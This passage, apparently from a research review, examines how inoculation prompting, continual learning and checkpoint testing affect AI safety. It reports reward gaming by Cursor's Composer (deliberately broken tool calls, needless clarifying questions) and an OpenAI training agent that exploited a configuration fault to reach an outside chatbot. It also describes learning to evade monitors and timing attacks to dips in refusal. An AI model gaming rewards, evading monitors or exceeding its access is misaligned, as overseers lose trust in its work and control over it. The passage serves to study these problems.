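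Deliberate cues leak in the same way. After inoculation with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt, GPT-4.1 also gave misaligned answers under harmless system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on data that led it to adopt the persona of Hitler in 31% of answers to a question about its name. Inoculation nearly eliminated this in most runs without a system prompt. With the inoculation prompt, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", the rate was close to 100%. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters brought the persona back in some runs. A second inoculation prompt leaked only under very similar wording, so the amount of leakage varies a lot.

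These failures resemble a routing error. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) examines whether a prompt brings the behavior back more strongly when it puts the model in an internal state close to the one the inoculation prompt produces. If so, the model may be selecting behaviors by similarity, much as *LoRAWeaver* selects adapters, and a prompt can be similar to the inoculation prompt in this sense without sharing its meaning.

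Even if the cue is a made-up word that no user would type by accident, ordinary words with a similar meaning can trigger the same behavior. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented "quarantine" token as the cue. The model's misalignment score rose from 0.21 under the default prompt to 0.38 in "sandbox mode", 0.43 in "simulation mode" and 0.51 in "quarantine mode". None of these prompts contained the token, but the model had learned what it meant.

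Training a model on its own answers can narrow the range of prompts that trigger misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt. When GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself, prompts similar or opposite to the inoculation prompt no longer caused misalignment. The exact prompt still did so in 11.6% of answers, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers. Using the model's own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced misalignment but did not eliminate it.

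A restored safety prompt gives no protection when someone runs the model without it. Inoculation can fail when the prompt contains the cue or anything similar, which a provider can't prevent when users write their own messages. A test of either method should therefore vary the wording and report the worst result as well as the average, because users who control the prompt can choose wording that produces the unsafe behavior.

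## Models that keep learning after release

In most experiments so far, researchers trained a model, stopped, and then tested it. A company that has released a model has to decide when the model's weights may change, and that decision determines which boundaries exist in practice.

| Arrangement | When the weights change | Natural moment for a safety test |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning service | During one job per upload | When the job ends |
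| Periodic releases | Between versions | Before each release |
| Frequent reinforcement learning from live use | Between checkpoints, every few hours | Before each checkpoint goes live |
| Learning during use | All the time | None, unless the operator creates one |

### From one upload to constant updates

A fine-tuning service has the clearest task boundaries, because each upload starts a separate job with a known end. Refusal can still weaken during the job, but the provider knows when to store a reference and run tests.

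Periodic releases are almost as simple. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual cycle as training, freezing, evaluating and deploying. Because the weights stay the same while people use the model, a safety test remains valid until the next release. A product can still seem to learn by looking up earlier chats or documents, but this changes only the model's input. The operator can delete a stored document that causes harm, which is more reliable than trying to remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

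These cycles are getting shorter. According to The Decoder, OpenAI wants automated tests that can keep pace with models it updates without full retraining.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, updates its coding model Composer far more often. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The company collects billions of tokens from users' work with the current checkpoint and turns their reactions into rewards. It then updates the weights, runs the new checkpoint through its test suites, and deploys it if nothing has become significantly worse. For Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

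Each checkpoint stays fixed while people use it, so this is the ordinary release cycle, only much faster. One checkpoint every five hours would mean about 1,750 versions a year. Jackson and colleagues list CursorBench, the company's own benchmark, among the tests. They don't mention any test of refusals or other safety behavior, though the company may well run some.

Cursor describes two ways in which Composer learned to exploit its reward. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to avoid a low reward by making a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The team noticed the second problem through monitoring and changed the reward. Users were asking for code all along, so a detector that looked for a new task would have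 found nothing.

A model could also update its weights during use, so that it never has a fixed version. The Oxford initiative describes a hypothetical coding assistant that learns from its users' satisfaction. Some users object when it refuses, often with good reason, because they are security professionals testing their own systems. The assistant learns that giving in after an objection usually pleases people, and its refusals weaken without any attack. Complying also pleases users with harmful aims, so the reward does not counteract this change.

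In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative judged that continual learning at scale had not yet reached frontier models. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) want an agent that learns throughout one uninterrupted deployment, without task labels, boundaries or resets. They list ten desirable properties for such an agent and know of no published evaluation that demonstrates all ten in one system.

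### Safety training is no longer the last step

A developer can now teach a model skills first, train it to behave safely afterward, and then test the result. If the weights never change again, safety training is the last training the model receives. Subramani, Arike and colleagues argue in *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 series of essays, that with continual learning, safety training no longer comes last.

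Their third essay, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, treats deployment as another phase of post-training, in which the model is trained to do well at whatever job it has. The developer doesn't choose the data for this phase, and much of it may reward the wrong things. People whose employers reward billable hours can become less honest about how they spend their time, and an agent might change similarly. Safety training would then be an earlier task that later data can overwrite.

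The essay concludes that tests run before release become less informative about the model people use months later. This can happen even if the weights stay frozen and the agent only accumulates memories. A tester can fill a memory bank with synthetic text of the right length, but imitating months of events that build on one another is much harder.

Removing dangerous material from the pretraining data helps less when an agent keeps learning, because it can learn the material after release. Filtering what the agent learns in use is also difficult. Current fine-tuning services filter the entire dataset at once, so a filter could notice a pattern across examples. A malicious user of a continually learning agent could supply the same examples one at a time, making the pattern harder to notice.

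Monitoring also creates a problem if the agent sees and learns from the monitor's scores of its outputs, because it is then in effect training to get past the monitor. The essay suggests keeping the agent's learning separate from those scores and not updating on any output the monitor rejects. The second rule applies to each example separately, so it needs no task boundary, but it only blocks harm that the monitor recognizes.

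The essay's argument rests on incentives and the order of training, not on measurements of how much safety a deployed agent would lose. Safety training was also never guaranteed to come last, as the later training of Olmo 3 and customers' fine-tuning have shown. Learning after release would change how much training follows the safety phase and who chooses the data. According to the essay, the risk is much smaller if updates can't take the model far from the tested version and people can read what it has learned.

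An operator could also repeat safety training after each round of further training. The essay proposes a daily cycle with a small amount of character training, which reinforces the assistant's intended values, before each redeployment. This could correct failures soon after they appear in use. However, it cautions that a method that works well for continually learning skills may not work for alignment.

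Developers test a model extensively before release and use expensive reinforcement learning to align it. Both steps assume a static model, and Chan argues in the talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that both cost too much to repeat constantly. In one of Chan's scenarios, every Fortune 500 company has its own model, updated every minute, which would produce 720,000 new versions a day.

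Cursor repeats reinforcement learning and automated tests on Composer in a five-hour cycle, which suggests that the claim about cost is too strong for small updates. But automated tests are a small part of what developers do before a major release, and experts who spend weeks looking for new ways to misuse a model can't repeat that work every five hours.

Chan lists some checks that need fewer resources, including classifiers that run while people use the model and *metamorphic testing*, which checks whether answers that should agree do agree. For example, a model that refuses a request in English should also refuse it in Spanish. Nobody has to write down the correct answer, but a model that complies in both languages also passes. Chan notes that nobody has applied these checks to continual learning and that they probably won't be enough.

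### Checkpoints that the operator imposes

An operator can periodically freeze a copy of the model, test it, and release it to users only if it passes, instead of testing every update. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes a similar arrangement as plausible for agents whose weights can change without limit. Companies would keep the learning agent mostly internal and release snapshots as often as they could test them thoroughly.

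OpenAI already uses gates of this kind for models in development. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into three stages. A safety review has to assess both the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

| Stage | Where people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
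| Research | In isolated environments | Isolation, monitoring |
| Internal deployment | In employees' daily work | Alignment, classifiers, monitoring |
| External deployment | Among the public | Alignment, classifiers, later investigation |

Before employees can use a model in their ordinary work, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easily people can monitor it. Some tests replay records of earlier coding work to see how the new model behaves. Public release requires further tests, with outside testers for the most capable models. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run.

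Such a gate is an administrative boundary, and it need not coincide with a change in the training data. Suppose an operator tests a model every 1,000 updates, and the training data change from coding to chemistry at update 1,400. The next test comes at update 2,000, after 600 updates on chemistry. This timing does not distort the test result itself, which describes the weights at update 2,000 regardless of how they were trained. If the new model fails, the operator can return to the copy from update 1,000.

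The same timing would be a serious problem for EWC, because importance weights computed at update 2,000 would come too late to describe coding. So a gate can replace a task boundary for testing and rollback, but not for a snapshot that has to describe the finished task. The operator also can't tell from the calendar that the model has learned chemistry. Unless somebody adds harmful chemistry requests to the test, the model can pass every gate while still answering such requests.

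Failures can also appear between review gates. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent in training exploited a configuration fault to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the job 2.5 hours later. The model was in the middle of the research stage, so no review would have caught it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that in July, limited internal use of another model revealed new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed. The company paused access and used the failures to write new tests.

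The more checkpoints a company tests, the more unsafe ones it will approve by mistake. If 1% of checkpoints are unsafe and the test misses 5% of those, a company with four releases a year will approve an unsafe one about once in 500 years, while a company with 1,750 checkpoints a year will do so nearly once a year. Retesting failed checkpoints adds to the risk. A checkpoint with only a 10% chance of passing each test has a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts, so an operator shouldn't keep retesting a checkpoint until it passes.

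A model can also adapt to a test it is given repeatedly. Chan warns of this especially when the results become part of the learning signal. Even if the operator keeps the test questions out of training, repeatedly changing the training recipe until checkpoints pass may fit the recipe to the test. Including some new questions at each gate would help reveal this.

The Oxford initiative suggests re-evaluating a model whenever it has drifted a set distance from the version that evaluators tested. A model that hardly changes would need few tests. Choosing the distance is hard because large internal changes can be harmless, as the earlier experiments with safety alarms found. The distance should also be measured from the original evaluated model, because small permitted changes can otherwise add up, as they did with renewed reference models.

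### A drop that recovers before the next test

Tests at wide intervals can miss a temporary failure. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, tested networks after every update, while most researchers tested only at the end of each task. They found that accuracy on old tasks fell sharply just after a switch to a new task and then partly or fully recovered, which they called the *stability gap*. It appeared with experience replay, GEM, LwF, EWC and Synaptic Intelligence, all of which are supposed to prevent forgetting.

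The next table shows the lowest accuracy the researchers observed on earlier tasks when they used experience replay. In Mini-DomainNet, a network has to recognize the same kinds of object in clip art, paintings, photographs and sketches.

| Interval between tests | Split MNIST | Mini-DomainNet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 update | 73.0% | 9.6% |
| 10 updates | 77.4% | 11.0% |
| 100 updates | 91.3% | 15.8% |

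Each Split MNIST task lasted about 500 updates, and testing every 100 updates missed the drop in accuracy to 73%. In a version of Split CIFAR-10 that presented each example only once, the final average accuracy was 41.8%, even though accuracy on every earlier task had fallen to zero at some point.

De Lange and colleagues propose an explanation based on the gradient. When a network has learned the old task well, its loss on that task is near a minimum, so the gradient is close to zero. The new task therefore determines the first updates almost entirely. These updates do some damage before the gradient from the old examples becomes large enough to repair it. EWC and LwF similarly start with nothing to counter the new task's gradient, because the current network and its reference are still identical.

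A small example shows that this can happen even when the two tasks don't conflict at all. Let the losses be

$$L_{\text{old}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\theta_1^2, \qquad L_{\text{new}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\theta_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\theta_2 - 1\right)^2.$$

Both losses are zero at $\theta_1 = 0$ and $\theta_2 = 2$. Suppose training starts at $\theta_1 = \theta_2 = 0$ and minimizes the sum of the two losses with a step size of 0.1. The new task can improve faster through $\theta_1$, so $\theta_1$ moves first, reaching about 0.40 after 13 steps and raising the old loss from 0 to 0.08. Then $\theta_2$ slowly rises toward 2 and $\theta_1$ returns toward 0. A test would show an old loss of only 0.012 at step 100 and almost zero at step 300.

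Here the training loss includes the whole old task, which is the best that replay could do. Real networks behave similarly. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) reports a severe drop even when the network trains on all the old and new data together, and concludes that better replay alone can't remove it. The path that training takes through the space of weights also matters.

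Reinforcement learning has the same problem. In *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026) trained agents on simple balancing tasks and let them keep practicing every earlier task. They tested the agents every 15 environment steps during the first 30,000 steps of each task. With all four algorithms, performance dropped sharply after at least one task switch. For two of them, models on the straight line between the weights before and after a task performed about as well as those at either end, but training had taken the agent through much worse weights.

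Larger changes in the data deepen the gap. De Lange and colleagues rotated the MNIST digits by a fixed angle from one task to the next. Increasing the angle from 10 to 80 degrees lowered the final average accuracy by 6.6 points, but the lowest accuracy on earlier tasks fell from 94.3% to 69.2%. *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2024) cites work that found the gap even when every task came from the same distribution. If language models behave this way, even starting on a new set of similar data after a gate could cause a drop.

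Language models do show temporary drops in ability. *Efficient Continual Pre-training by Mitigating the Stability Gap* (2024) found that models trained further on medical text first became worse at medical tasks and then improved. Their predictions of medical Wikipedia articles improved steadily during this training, so that measure alone would not have revealed the drop.

### Does refusal have a stability gap?

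No published experiment seems to have measured temporary drops in refusal. Most of the refusal studies in earlier sections tested models at the end of each task, when a temporary drop would already be over. Nghiem and colleagues examined checkpoints much more closely but did not measure refusals.

There is some reason to expect a gap when a method protects refusal with replay or a reference model. A safety-trained model already refuses the stored requests, so their gradient is small at first. SafeGrad's safety gradient starts at exactly zero. Plain fine-tuning, by contrast, contains nothing that would restore the old behavior. *RefusalGuard* reports that when a Llama model trained on ten harmful examples, measures of its refusal mechanism simply declined, a loss that a test at the end of training would catch.

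In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, the probability that a model refused a normal prompt reached about 10% during the early and middle phases of safety training. This suggests that a test at the end of training can miss faults that appear earlier. It is the closest observation to a model briefly refusing too little after a switch, but because it concerns refusing too much, it doesn't show whether models briefly stop refusing harmful requests.

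De Lange and colleagues also propose a measure that would suit such an experiment. *Windowed forgetting* is the largest drop between an earlier and a later test within a window of $w$ consecutive tests:

$$\max_{m < n}\left(A_m - A_n\right),$$

where $A_m$ is the score at test $m$. Suppose a model's refusal rate in five successive tests is 98%, 97%, 71%, 90% and 97%. Comparing only the first and last gives a loss of one point, while windowed forgetting gives 27. Unlike backward transfer, it doesn't require anyone to know when a task ended. It can miss slow erosion, however. If refusal falls by one point per test for 40 tests, a window of ten shows a drop of only nine points, so the operator should also compare each result with the original model.

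### How often to test

The right interval depends on how long a dip lasts. If refusal stays low for $L$ updates and the operator tests every $T$ updates, the chance that at least one test falls inside the dip is

$$\min\left(1, \frac{L}{T}\right),$$

provided the timing of the tests has nothing to do with the dip. A test every 100 updates has a 30% chance of landing in a dip of 30 updates. To be certain of landing in it, the operator has to test at least every 30 updates.

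To detect a dip in safety, a test must fall inside the dip and include enough questions. For deep dips, many small tests work better than a few large ones. Asking 20 harmful questions every ten updates requires as many answers as asking 200 every 100 updates. If the attack success rate is normally 2% and a small test raises an alarm when at least three of its 20 answers are unsafe, about 0.7% of tests will raise a false alarm, or about seven over 10,000 updates. The operator could check each alarm with a larger test. If the attack success rate jumps to 40% for 30 updates, three small tests will fall inside the dip, each with a 99.6% chance of detecting it.

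A small drop in safety behavior is much harder to detect than a large one, because detecting a small change in the attack success rate takes hundreds of questions, and a brief drop may end before the model has answered them.

Knowing when the task switches would reduce the amount of testing needed. The operator could test after each of the first 100 updates on the new data, when a dip in refusal is most likely, and much less often afterward. With 200 questions per test, those first 100 tests would require 20,000 answers, as many as testing every 100 updates over a run of 10,000 updates. Researchers could use the same schedule to find out whether refusal has a stability gap. In a stream without clear switches, the operator would have to test frequently throughout.

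De Lange and colleagues suggest testing a copy on separate hardware while the original continues to learn, but this delays the results. If the model updates once a minute and a test takes 20 minutes, a dip lasting 30 updates is two thirds over before anyone can know about it. If the model learns while people use it, its users would be exposed to the dip. Someone who could influence the data might deliberately cause an abrupt change, then send harmful requests while refusal is weak.

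Developers can shield users from most dips in safety behavior by releasing only frozen copies that have passed a test, though these copies will be slightly out of date. If a copy is frozen during a dip and the test misses the fault, users have the weakened model until the next release, even though the version still in training may have recovered within minutes.
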